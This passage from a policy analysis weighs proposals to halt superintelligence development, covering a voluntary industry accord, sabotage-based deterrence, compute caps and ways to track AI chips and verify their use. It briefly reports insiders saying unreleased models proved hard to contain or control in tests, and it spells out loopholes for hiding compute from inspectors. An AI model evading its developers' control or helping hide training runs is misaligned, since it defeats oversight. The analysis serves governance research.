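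On this reasoning, the accord is better than waiting for a treaty because companies can act at once, without the consent of Congress or any foreign government. The timing gives this argument some support, since the companies signed within weeks of Amodei's essay, while a treaty would take years. Sacks's position is also surprisingly similar to that of Häggström, who wants companies to stop without waiting for anyone, though Sacks told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

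But the accord does not contain the agreement that Sacks recommends. A company could set up all four layers and still start training a superintelligence. Competing companies that did agree to stop might break antitrust law, which is why they had asked for an exemption. Product liability is a weak deterrent against the largest disasters, because a company can't pay out more than it owns and nobody could sue after an extinction. It may do more about smaller harms. Constantin notes that from 9 December European law treats standalone software as a product under strict liability, so injured people do not have to prove negligence.

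On 4 October, Trump appointed Clayton to lead a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its report on risks and opportunities is due within 120 days. Riley reports that its charter combines planning for AI-enabled threats with "preventing overregulation". On 3 December, the task force and the six companies agreed the accord's first deadlines. According to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company must hire an external auditor by 31 December and has until January to meet other deadlines on control standards and board reviews. Faisal points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (2026) that there is no penalty for missing a date.

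Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight (*Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, 2026). Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, asks who will audit the auditors (*Schellman CEO*, 2026). Her firm sells accredited AI audits, so she would gain from stricter standards, but her question is fair because an auditor chosen and paid by the company has a reason to keep the client happy.

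The accord may also fall short of what the public wants. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken shortly before the signing, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 percent thought slowing AI development would be good, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

### Deterrence by sabotage

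Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that governments deter attempts to build superintelligence by threatening to sabotage them. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

Suppose one state is close to building superintelligence. If it keeps control of the system, it can dominate its rivals. If it loses control, the rivals may die along with everyone else. They lose either way, so they have a strong motive to stop the project first. Data centres are large and fragile, which gives them the means. A state that expects sabotage has little reason to make the attempt. The measures would become more severe in steps:

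1. Spies find out how far a rival's project has got.
2. Agents or hackers covertly spoil training runs.
3. If that fails, the state openly attacks data centres or their power supply with cyberweapons.
4. As a last resort, it bombs the data centres.

To keep such attacks from leading to war, states would explain these steps to each other in advance, build data centres far from cities and leave ordinary AI services alone. Inspections could reassure them that a rival had no dangerous project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang combine deterrence with efforts to keep chips and model weights (a model's trained parameters) away from terrorists, and with investment in domestic chip-making. They argue that states have a motive for sabotage whether or not governments adopt the doctrine.

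Perfect deterrence would stop every state from building superintelligence, which is what advocates of a halt want. But states could still race right up to the forbidden point, so success would depend on whether their rivals recognised it in time. Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), doubts that they could. A data centre automating AI research may look much like one answering customers' questions, so rivals could miss a real attempt to build superintelligence or attack a harmless project. David Abecassis, who co-wrote MIRI's draft, argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that AI might improve itself too quickly for others to notice and respond, so the line would have to be drawn earlier. That would bring the scheme closer to a halt, and states would have to agree on where the line lay.

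The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also weaker than MAIM's name suggests. A nuclear state deters an attack by threatening to retaliate, so it can wait until it has been hit. Under MAIM, a state has to strike before its rival succeeds, relying on its own intelligence. In a 2025 commentary, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research institute RAND warned that this could make the competition less stable. A successful strike might also gain little time if the rival had copied its model to other sites. MIRI's draft allows sabotage and bombing too, but normally only after a complaint, an inspection and a ruling. MAIM has no comparable procedure, so a government that misread its intelligence could bomb a nuclear-armed rival by mistake.

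## Would a limit on training compute stop progress?

The detailed plans for a halt all rely on measuring training compute, although their drafters are worried about capability. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it, while a developer can estimate how much computation the training will take. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) gives a similar reason for the compute thresholds in existing law, which help regulators identify possibly dangerous systems early, though imperfectly.

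A halt relies more heavily on training compute than existing law does. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP may pose "systemic risk", so its developer has to evaluate it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) supports using compute to trigger such scrutiny, but argues that it should not directly decide high-stakes questions. Compute is a less direct guide to risk than capability, which is itself imperfect. A screening rule that catches a harmless model delays the company, whereas a prohibition that misses a dangerous model means the halt has failed. Scher and colleagues therefore set their limit below the level at which they expected models built with mid-2025 methods to be dangerous.

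### How to calculate training compute

Developers estimate the computation in a training run with a simple formula:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training data. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the model. Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those parameters count. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses the same approximation.

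Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^10 × 2 × 10^12 = 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. That is between the MIRI draft's two thresholds, so the developer would need inspectors' approval to train the model.

The draft's limit on undeclared chips follows from similar arithmetic. An H100 can do about 10^15 useful operations a second if it works with 8-bit numbers and runs at half its top speed. Sixteen of them do 1.6 × 10^16, so they would reach the Monitored Threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about a week and the Strict Threshold of 10^24 in about two years. Few people would wait two years for a model that others could train in days, so the limit is a reasonable barrier to prohibited runs. It is a much weaker barrier to runs that only need approval, because the owner of 16 undeclared chips could train the model in the example in under three months without telling anyone.

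The drafters also have to define what counts as an operation. Developers now mostly train with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers because chips process them faster than 32-bit ones. The MIRI draft counts an operation on an 8-bit number as a whole operation, so a developer can't perform more operations under the limit by using less precise numbers. Miotti's 2023 treaty defines FLOP as 32-bit operations. Taken literally, that leaves out most modern training, though negotiators could correct the mistake in one line.

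### Four plans compared

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre proposes a much higher cap than MIRI does, along with a separate limit on how fast a finished model may run. The table compares his plan with three others.

| Plan | Oversight begins | Prohibition begins | Running finished models | Response to better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti's draft treaty (2023) | 10^21 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | Banned for models above the cap | Review of the cap at least once a year |
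| *A Narrow Path* (2024) | Licences that depend partly on training compute | Superintelligence, and systems with certain dangerous abilities | Licensed | Ban on AI systems that improve other AI systems |
| *Keep the Future Human* (2025) | 10^25 FLOP, or 10^18 FLOP per second | 10^27 FLOP | At most 10^20 FLOP per second | An international agency can lower or raise the cap |
| MIRI draft (2025) | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for further training of older models | Allowed for existing models | Restrictions on research; thresholds can change |

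*A Narrow Path* depends least on a single number, because it also prohibits systems based on what they can do. In a briefing for governments, ControlAI similarly proposes that regulators look at scores on tests of general intelligence as well as compute. Such tests would catch a small but unusually capable model, though only after its developer had trained it.

Training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP by the estimate Scher and colleagues use, slightly more than DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. All three models exceed the caps in the MIRI draft and the 2023 treaty, but even gpt-oss-120B used only a two-hundredth of the compute Aguirre would allow. The developers of the strongest 2026 models do not publish their training compute. Those models almost certainly exceed 10^24 FLOP, but outsiders can only estimate whether any has passed 10^27.

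Aguirre's cap is a thousand times higher than MIRI's, partly because it has a narrower aim. No training run had reached it when he proposed it, and 100,000 H100s would take about four months to do so. He thinks a cap at this level could probably prevent a runaway to superintelligence, but concedes that it is unlikely to prevent AGI powerful enough to disrupt society. He relies on licensing and strict liability to deal with that risk. Anyone who expects AGI to turn itself into superintelligence within months has reason to doubt that his cap leaves a large enough safety margin.

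### How quickly better algorithms weaken a limit

MIRI bases its case for restricting research on the 3-fold yearly gain estimated in a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, most of whom worked at the research group Epoch AI. They collected results for about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law, an equation for how a model's errors fall as its size and training data grow. They then estimated how much models improved each year at the same size and with the same amount of data. The compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a gain of nearly 3-fold a year. The 95 percent confidence interval for the halving time is about 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to a yearly gain of between 1.8-fold and more than 5-fold.

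If progress continues at 3-fold a year, in four years developers will be able to do 3^4 = 81 times as much with a given amount of compute. To stay as strict as it is now, the limit of 16 undeclared chips would have to fall to 16/81 of a chip. That is about a fifth of one H100, or roughly the computing power of a high-end gaming graphics card.

Newer research suggests that the gain may be faster. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines scores on 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, to place 179 models on one scale of capability. The researchers used three families of Meta's Llama models to measure how much capability rises with compute when the training method stays the same, and attributed the rest of the improvement at the frontier to better methods. Their central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls 6-fold a year, or 9-fold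 if one follows the most efficient models of each period instead of the most capable.

These estimates are very uncertain. The 6-fold figure has a range of 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold, mainly because results differed widely across the three Llama families. The table shows what some of the rates would mean if research continued freely.

| Yearly gain | Basis | Equivalent of the 16-chip limit after four years | Time until one chip can do the work of 16 |
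|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | Slow end of the 2024 estimate | 1.5 chips | 4.7 years |
| 3-fold | Figure used by MIRI | 0.2 chips | 2.5 years |
| 6-fold | Central estimate of 2025 | 0.01 chips | 1.5 years |
| 9-fold | 2025 estimate for the most efficient models | 0.002 chips | 1.3 years |

The 2025 paper also estimates how much progress would remain if compute stopped growing. Frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year on its scale, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Better methods alone would have added about 0.3 units a year, so a freeze on compute would have removed slightly less than half of the progress. But the estimate for better methods ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 units, so the freeze might have removed anywhere from very little of the progress to most of it.

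Evidence also suggests that a cap would slow the improvement of algorithms. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed well-known improvements from small models one at a time and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Together, these improvements reduced the compute needed by a factor of less than 10, while earlier work had estimated a total gain of 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023. Some methods evidently help more as training runs grow. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the older design it replaced to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher level. The researchers extrapolated to the larger runs of 2023 and attributed 88 percent of the gain they could reconstruct, on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer and a better balance between model size and data.

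If they are right, much of what looked like steady invention came from growing budgets, and a cap on compute would slow both the growth in budgets and the progress that came from it. The owner of a small hidden cluster would gain least from new methods, so the table above would be too pessimistic about small clusters. But the largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, and the experiments covered pre-training, not the later stages where much recent progress has occurred. The transformer is also already public, and a run just below 10^24 FLOP is large enough to benefit from it. The study is a good reason to doubt that methods improve at the same rate at every scale, but not to assume that progress below the cap would stop.

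Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) gives a still faster rate, estimating that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. This figure doesn't belong in the table above because it measures the cost of using a model, which also falls when chips get cheaper, companies cut their prices or a small model learns from a large one. It does matter for a halt that allows people to keep running models, because the same money will pay for much more use each year.

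Lowering the cap to keep up with better methods, as Miotti and Aguirre propose, may work only for a while. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the necessary computation fell 2.5-fold a year, and admits that at such a rate a limit "would not be a useful one for very long". Even an imperfect ban on research into better methods would help a great deal. If it slowed efficiency gains from 3-fold a year to 3-fold every three years, developers would need nearly 13 years, instead of a little over four, to do with 10^22 FLOP what now takes 10^24. A ban might still miss a sudden breakthrough. Scher and colleagues point out that today's models need far more data than a person does to learn the same thing, which suggests that much more efficient methods exist.

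### Training that a simple count misses

After pre-training, developers improve many models through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training procedure makes the successful behaviour more likely. Generating each token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about six. If a model makes ten attempts of equal length and learns from one, generating the attempts takes about 20 operations per parameter for every 6 used in learning. An inspector who counted only the learning would miss about three quarters of the computation. The MIRI draft's definition of a training run covers any process that optimises a model's parameters and mentions reinforcement learning. It can be read to include the attempts, but it would be clearer if it mentioned them explicitly.

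A harder problem is that a little extra training can add a lot to a strong model. The MIRI draft therefore sets a lower limit for further training of existing models, but the limit applies to each run separately, not to the total across runs. A developer could train an old model for 9 × 10^21 FLOP, just below the level that needs approval, and do the same again the following week. Sixteen H100s could complete more than 50 such runs in a year, for a total of over 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The general promise not to advance towards superintelligence might cover this, but the main purpose of a numerical limit is to avoid arguments about what such a promise covers.

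Aguirre's method of counting, set out in the *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human*, closes this gap by including all the computation that contributed to a model. A developer who trains an existing model further has to add the new computation to the original amount, so the total grows with every run.

The same rule also covers distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. The student can become much more capable than other models trained with the same compute, because most of the compute behind its abilities went into training the teacher. Suppose a teacher took 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train and its student took 10^23. Aguirre's accounting would count the student as 5.1 × 10^24 FLOP, the sum of the two. The MIRI draft would count it as 10^23, so inspectors could approve the run, although they would see the training data and could refuse a run that depended on a stronger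 model's answers. They would not review runs below 10^22 FLOP. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their 2025 estimate, so it does not measure how much a developer could gain from distillation during a halt.

Aguirre's accounts would be hard to keep, however. Anyone can question a model and save the answers, and nothing in the saved text proves where it came from. Much of the public internet also now contains AI-written text. His rule stops tracing computation back once a person has significantly changed the material, so an inspector would have to decide how much editing is significant for billions of pages. Applying the rule only to data that a developer had deliberately generated or bought would be more practical, though some distillation would go uncounted.

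### Models that already exist

A cap on new training does not limit the use of existing models, and using more compute to run a model can make it more capable. Reasoning models are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before they answer. In Ho and colleagues' data, every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. Their 2025 paper finds that frontier capability grew almost twice as fast after about April 2024 as before. Their method often detects accelerations that did not happen, but METR's measurements of task length show a similar change. A treaty drafted in 2023 to cover only pre-training would not have limited the main source of progress over the next two years.

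Developers can also run many copies of a model and divide a problem among them. Running a model with 100 billion active parameters takes about 2 × 10^11 operations per token. Suppose that 16 H100s run it at a tenth of their training speed, because running a model uses chips less efficiently than training does. They could then run about 160 copies at 50 tokens a second each, enough for a small research group. Under the same assumptions, a developer at Aguirre's limit of 10^20 operations a second could run a million copies. His limit would prevent anyone from using a whole industry's chips for one system, but it would still allow an enormous automated workforce. The MIRI draft does not limit total inference at declared sites, where most of the chips would be.

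Once a developer has published a model's weights, no later rule can recall them. The MIRI draft lets people keep using models they have already downloaded. That was tolerable in 2025, because the draft did not consider those models dangerous, but it becomes less so with every stronger model released before a halt begins.

A cap on training would not remove models that already exist. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 2026) reports that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. The report relies on insiders, some of whom think the problem can be solved. Under the MIRI draft, the companies could not train these models much further, but they could still run them. Negotiators would have to decide whether companies must delete such models, store them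 under joint guard or use them only for approved purposes. They would also have to consider theft, because a thief could get such a model without doing a prohibited training run.

Each of these gaps has a possible remedy. Inspectors can add up the compute used in successive runs, count a teacher model's training compute towards its student's total, and limit the use of the strongest models. But together these remedies would require inspectors to supervise what data developers use, where their models came from and what those models are doing. The limit would then lose most of the simplicity that made a rule about one number attractive.

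### Whether a halt would still come in time

The design by Scher and colleagues depends on stopping before AI can substantially automate AI research, because models that discover more efficient algorithms could make up for missing chips. That condition may no longer hold. Anthropic says it has met its own threshold for dramatically faster research, which suggests that at least one leading company has substantially automated its research or is close, even though people still choose many of the problems and judge the results. A training cap would still help, because even an excellent automated researcher needs chips to test its ideas.

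Inside a company, models work with expert colleagues and can test ideas in very large experiments. Under the agreement, they could legally do neither, so the acceleration inside a company does not show how fast they would improve algorithms under a halt. The important question is how much a strong model, running on permitted or hidden chips, could reduce the compute needed for a given capability.

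An experiment could measure how well AI models can improve training methods with limited compute. Evaluators would give the best available models, including unreleased ones, 1,000 H100s for six months, enough for about 1,500 training runs of 10^22 FLOP. The models would try to find a training method that reached a fixed score on secret tests with less compute. A team of human researchers would attempt the same task with the same number of chips and no AI, and a third team would include both humans and models. The teams could not train on the outputs of stronger models, except in a separate trial designed to measure distillation. Because results from small runs may not hold at larger scale, the evaluators would then test the winning methods in a few runs closer to 10^24 FLOP. They would have to keep those methods secret, since a halt is meant to prevent such advances.

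At the 3-fold yearly rate, the human team would cut the necessary compute by a factor of about 1.7 in six months. If the models working alone achieved almost nothing, a cap combined with a ban on human research could remain effective for many years. If the models matched the human team, they would continue the research despite the ban, and the agreement would need strict limits on inference from the start.

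## Could AI chips be found and their use checked?

Inspectors can enforce a limit on training compute only if they know where AI chips are and what they are being used for. They would have to locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory, and verify how monitored data centres use them. Locating and tracking could begin with sales records and site visits. Verifying use is harder, and most of the equipment for it is still in development.

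### The world's stock of AI chips

By the end of 2025 the leading chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* The number of physical chips is lower, because one new chip can do the work of several H100s. Epoch AI says the stock tripled during 2025. Its *AI chips* dataset, updated in November 2026, reports that the computing power sold each quarter doubles every nine months. At that rate the total would reach roughly 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026.

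Five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 percent of this computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Of all the AI computing power sold since 2022, 72 percent went to the United States and about 10 percent to China, so the two governments could find about four fifths of it on their own territory. ChinaTalk puts China's supply higher, at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or an eighth of the world's total, because it also counts chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

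Public data don't show who owns the rest. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns "a significant minority" of the stock to unnamed "Other" customers. The sellers presumably know who bought these chips, so they aren't necessarily hidden. Smuggled chips are a greater problem.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents (90 percent confidence interval 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, in breach of American export controls. That is about 3 percent of the world's stock and a third of China's. The researchers combined two estimates. For the first, they added up the known cases, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and assumed that investigators and journalists had probably found about a quarter of the trade. For the second, they multiplied the number of Chinese dealers by the amount each was likely to sell. The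 results, about 530,000 and 700,000, are fairly close, but both depend on guesses about unobserved smuggling.

Later evidence also points to a large trade in restricted chips. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion of servers to China (Juniewicz, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*). *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, which is probably a million H100-equivalents or more.

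These smugglers were evading export controls, not a halt. Selling such chips is legal inside China, so many owners might register them if the Chinese government joined an agreement. But the trade shows that hundreds of thousands of chips can be sold without accurate official records. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Inspectors would find the remotely accessed chips more easily because they are in commercial data centres in other countries.

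### Locating existing chips

An appendix to the MIRI draft describes how governments would find the chips already in use. Each government would search its own territory, and the other members would check that it had not missed or hidden any.

The search would start with mandatory reports from everyone who has more than 16 H100-equivalents. Officials would compare these reports with several years of sales records from chip designers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. Foreign inspectors would need to check only a sample of the records. Scher and colleagues expect even secret government projects to have bought most of their chips through channels that left a trace.

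The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, shows how such a comparison works. According to reporting that Epoch AI cites, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Investigators can use the gap of about 50,000 to decide where to look, but it does not prove smuggling, since some of the chips may have been in storage or on their way to a site.

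Large sites can also be detected from outside. A data centre with more than 10,000 H100s usually has its own electrical substation and gives off enough heat for satellites to detect. One with hundreds of thousands of chips needs transmission lines, which are visible even in commercial satellite pictures. Burying the lines would take a long time, and the digging would show up in satellite pictures. Other industries also use a lot of power, so inspectors might have to visit every aluminium smelter to check that nobody had turned it into a data centre.

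For smaller sites, governments would depend more on people. They could interview cooling engineers, hardware sellers and construction workers, reward whistleblowers, and watch repair shops and the black market. Police could pose as buyers or sellers of unregistered chips, though only in their own country. Governments could also offer owners money or cheap electricity to move their chips to a monitored building, and buy broken chips to prevent secret repairs.

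The table gives the draft's timetable and the methods it rates as very useful to foreign inspectors.

| Size of cluster (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Monitoring begins by | Most useful methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | Reports, sales records, inspections, satellites, power data, whistleblowers |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | The same, plus black-market monitoring |
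| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Reports, sales records, inspections, black-market monitoring, whistleblowers |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | The same as for 1,000 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Reports, sales records, black-market monitoring, whistleblowers |

Most of the deadlines roughly match the time a cluster would need to reach the Strict Threshold. The largest sites are an exception, because they could finish a prohibited run before the first inspectors were set up. Under the draft, governments should therefore find these sites and prepare them for monitoring before the agreement takes effect. Since a few large sites hold most of the world's chips, most computing power would come under monitoring within days, while the search for small clusters would continue for two years.

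No government has tried such a search, and the ratings are the drafters' own judgement. In an earlier study from the same institute, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) were less optimistic about finding secret sites. They thought searching for data centres might work above about 50,000 chips, while the later draft rates satellites as very useful from 10,000. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, most of them probably without AI chips, and satellites are unlikely to show which ones have them. Several small sites may also be able to train one model together. Scher and Thiergart would therefore concentrate on tracking the chips themselves.

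### Tracking new chips

New chips are easier to follow because they come from few places. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design the large majority. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones, and many of those plants belong to TSMC in Taiwan. They print the smallest patterns on silicon with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML of the Netherlands sells. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* explains that the chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory beside the processor that supply it with data. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it.

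At each plant, inspectors would count the chips leaving and record each one's unique identifier. Every company that handled a chip afterwards would sign for it, until inspectors at a data centre confirmed it had arrived. Cameras and guards at the gates would then show whether anyone removed it. Inspectors could also compare records from different suppliers. If a chip designer reported a million finished chips but had bought enough memory for 1.2 million, it would have to account for the other 200,000. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up a chip registry in less than a year and joint monitoring of data-centre gates in less than two. American and Soviet inspectors monitored gates in a similar way under nuclear arms treaties.

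China is the hardest case because it is building its own supply chain. According to Epoch AI, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power there, though controls on chip-making equipment have made large-scale production more expensive. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. But as Chinese production grows, Western sales records will cover a smaller share of China's chips, so an agreement would need inspectors inside Chinese plants. Scher and Thiergart expect the scarcity of EUV machines and other critical parts to prevent secret chip production for years, unless very capable AI helps somebody find another way to make chips.

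Servers in known places could also check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes less than 10 milliseconds, the chip must be less than 1,000 kilometres from the server. Its owner could make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but couldn't make it seem closer, because the signal can't travel any faster. The chip would prove its identity with a secret digital key, so anyone who extracted the key could have another machine answer in its place.

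*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) reports that American policymakers are interested in the method mainly as a way to catch smugglers. Scher and Thiergart estimate that the method would take two to four years to develop. H100s already have the key it needs, but nobody knows whether that key would withstand an attack by a government that has the chip. The method only works for chips connected to the internet, so it would do little to help find a cluster that a state had decided to hide.

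### Telling training from inference

A registered chip might be answering customers' questions or training a prohibited model. In Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, researchers from RAND and elsewhere divide the inspector's job into four checks:

1. The owner really did the work it declared.
2. That work was within the rules.
3. The declared chips did no other large-scale work.
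4. There are no large undeclared clusters.

A state that wants to cheat will look for the check that is easiest to evade, so a verification system is about as strong as its weakest check.

The simplest way to prevent large training runs is to limit the connections between chips. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange corrections to its parameters. For a model with 100 billion parameters, one round of corrections is about 200 gigabytes. Chips that only run a finished model can work in small groups and send out little more than text. Inspectors could therefore divide a data centre into pods of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and slow ones between pods.

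Under the assumptions used earlier for running models, a pod of 128 H100s running a model of that size would produce 64,000 tokens a second, or about a quarter of a megabyte of text. Sending one round of corrections through a connection just fast enough for that text would take nine days. A connection a hundred times faster would still take two hours, while an ordinary training run completes a round in seconds or minutes.

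Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the most promising methods if governments need verification soon. It requires only small changes to existing network equipment, plus cameras and visits by inspectors, who never see the owner's code. It would make some permitted work harder, such as generating video, which needs faster connections than generating text. New training methods that exchange corrections less often could weaken it.

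The method also could not enforce a halt like MIRI's by itself. Slow connections could prevent a company from combining thousands of chips for a frontier-scale run, but a single pod of 128 H100s with no outside connection could reach the Monitored Threshold of 10^22 FLOP in less than a day and the Strict Threshold in three months. Smaller pods would help, though a large model may not fit on a few chips.

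Inspectors could also measure a chip's electricity use from outside. Training and inference tend to produce different patterns, but a government could disguise one as the other at some loss of speed. The measurements would be more reliable if inspectors first saw the code and recorded the pattern of an approved task. Afterwards they would only need to check that the pattern stayed the same.

### Checking the owner's records

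A more precise method is to repeat some of the work. The owner records every task its chips perform and keeps enough information to rerun it. Inspectors pick tasks at random, rerun them on other computers and compare the results.

A small random sample can be enough. If 1 percent of the records are false, 300 randomly chosen checks have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one of them. That figure assumes that each check works perfectly, but the same computation can give slightly different results on different chips, so inspectors have to allow some difference without allowing enough to hide a violation. Baker and colleagues also list a problem that nobody has fully solved, how to recognise code and data designed to pass the test.

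Even if every record is true, some work may be missing from the records. Inspectors therefore add up the recorded work and compare it with what the chips could have done. At the speed assumed above, 10,000 H100s can perform about 3.2 × 10^26 operations in a year. A run at MIRI's Strict Threshold would take 0.3 percent of that, so if the inspectors' total were off by 1 percent, the owner could hide three such runs. At a site with a million H100-equivalents, the owner could hide 300 runs within the same percentage error.

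Much of the research on verification is about detecting larger violations. Baker and colleagues, for example, consider the use of thousands of chips for several months. Three thousand H100s working for three months perform more than 2 × 10^25 operations, over 20 times the Strict Threshold. Their methods might be good enough to enforce a cap like Aguirre's, at 10^27 FLOP, and still miss many runs that MIRI's draft prohibits. Negotiators would have to either set a limit that inspectors could enforce or let inspectors examine the code much more closely.

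The records are also extremely sensitive, because they include a company's training methods and model weights, and in some cases military secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing the checks in a "mutually verified data center", which each side would examine until it was satisfied that the building could not leak information. The centre would take in large amounts of data and release little more than a verdict on compliance. Nobody has built such a centre, and rival intelligence services would both have to trust it.

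### Security features in and around the chips

Two existing chip features could help with the checks. Secure boot is meant to let a chip start only with approved software, and that software could log what the chip does. Confidential computing encrypts data so that only an agreed program can read it. An inspector could then test a company's model without seeing the model or showing the company the test. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot safety evaluation with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit. But Baker and colleagues think a determined state could probably break the versions now on sale.

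Governments would also have to trust secure chips developed in other countries. Most AI chips are designed in the United States, and Chinese officials might suspect that they contain backdoors, as American officials would with Huawei's chips. One remedy is for each side to pick finished chips at random, take them apart and compare them with the published design. Researchers are still working on a reliable way to do this for chips this complex.

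Separate devices are easier for both sides to examine. A network tap copies the data passing between chips so inspectors can compare it with the declared work. A small secure processor could sit beside each AI chip in a sealed box that would disable the chip if anyone opened it. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that such a processor would take one or two years to develop and about another year to produce and install. They expected building equivalent security into AI chips to take perhaps three to five years, after which owners would need more than a year to replace most of their old chips.

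If these devices could slow a chip down or switch it off as well as observe it, whoever controlled them would have power over hospitals and companies that depended on AI. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any slowdown or shutdown.

### How ready the methods are

The table compares the main methods. Most of the development times are Scher and Thiergart's estimates from 2024 and assume strong political support.

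| Method | Time to develop | What inspectors would see | Experience so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and counts | Under 1 year | Sites and numbers of chips | Inspectors count nuclear material in a similar way |
| Joint monitoring of gates | Under 2 years | Everything that enters or leaves | Used in nuclear arms control |
| Location reports by chips | 2–4 years | Approximate location | Some chips have the necessary key |
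| Limits on connections | Short, with existing equipment | Network layout, but no code | Standard equipment could do it |
| Re-running sampled work | Up to 5 years for a jointly trusted data centre | Code and data, ideally only inside that centre | Pilot on one rack |
| Processor beside each chip | 2–3 years including installation | Depends on its program | Early design work |
| Security inside the chip | 3–5 years, plus replacement of old chips | Potentially everything, but could report very little | On sale, but probably not secure against states |
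| Interviews and whistleblowers | Little preparation | Whatever staff know | Long used in arms control |

Harack and colleagues conclude that states cannot yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after about five years of serious effort. They deliberately assumed difficult conditions, in which developers can train models across many small sites, algorithms improve quickly, and the rules must cover even secret military and intelligence work. Scher and Thiergart are somewhat more hopeful about an agreement that governments need soon, because inspectors with enough physical access can make up for much of the missing technology. The two views are compatible if governments will admit foreign inspectors to their most sensitive data centres, which most would refuse to do today.

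Some of the equipment is now being built. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a post from the summer of 2026 by the engineering firm Amodo, describes the firm's pilot system for re-running work, which uses network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Amodo is also working on power analysis and on ways to prove that a chip's memory is empty. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a test site with racks of H100 servers, where a government-funded red team (testers who act as cheats) decides how to attack the equipment and publishes the results, including failures. The post describes both projects from the builders' side and reports no results. Still, Lucid's test site is the right kind of project, because a demonstration without attackers would provide little evidence of whether the equipment could stop a government from cheating.

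### A hidden site with 10,000 chips

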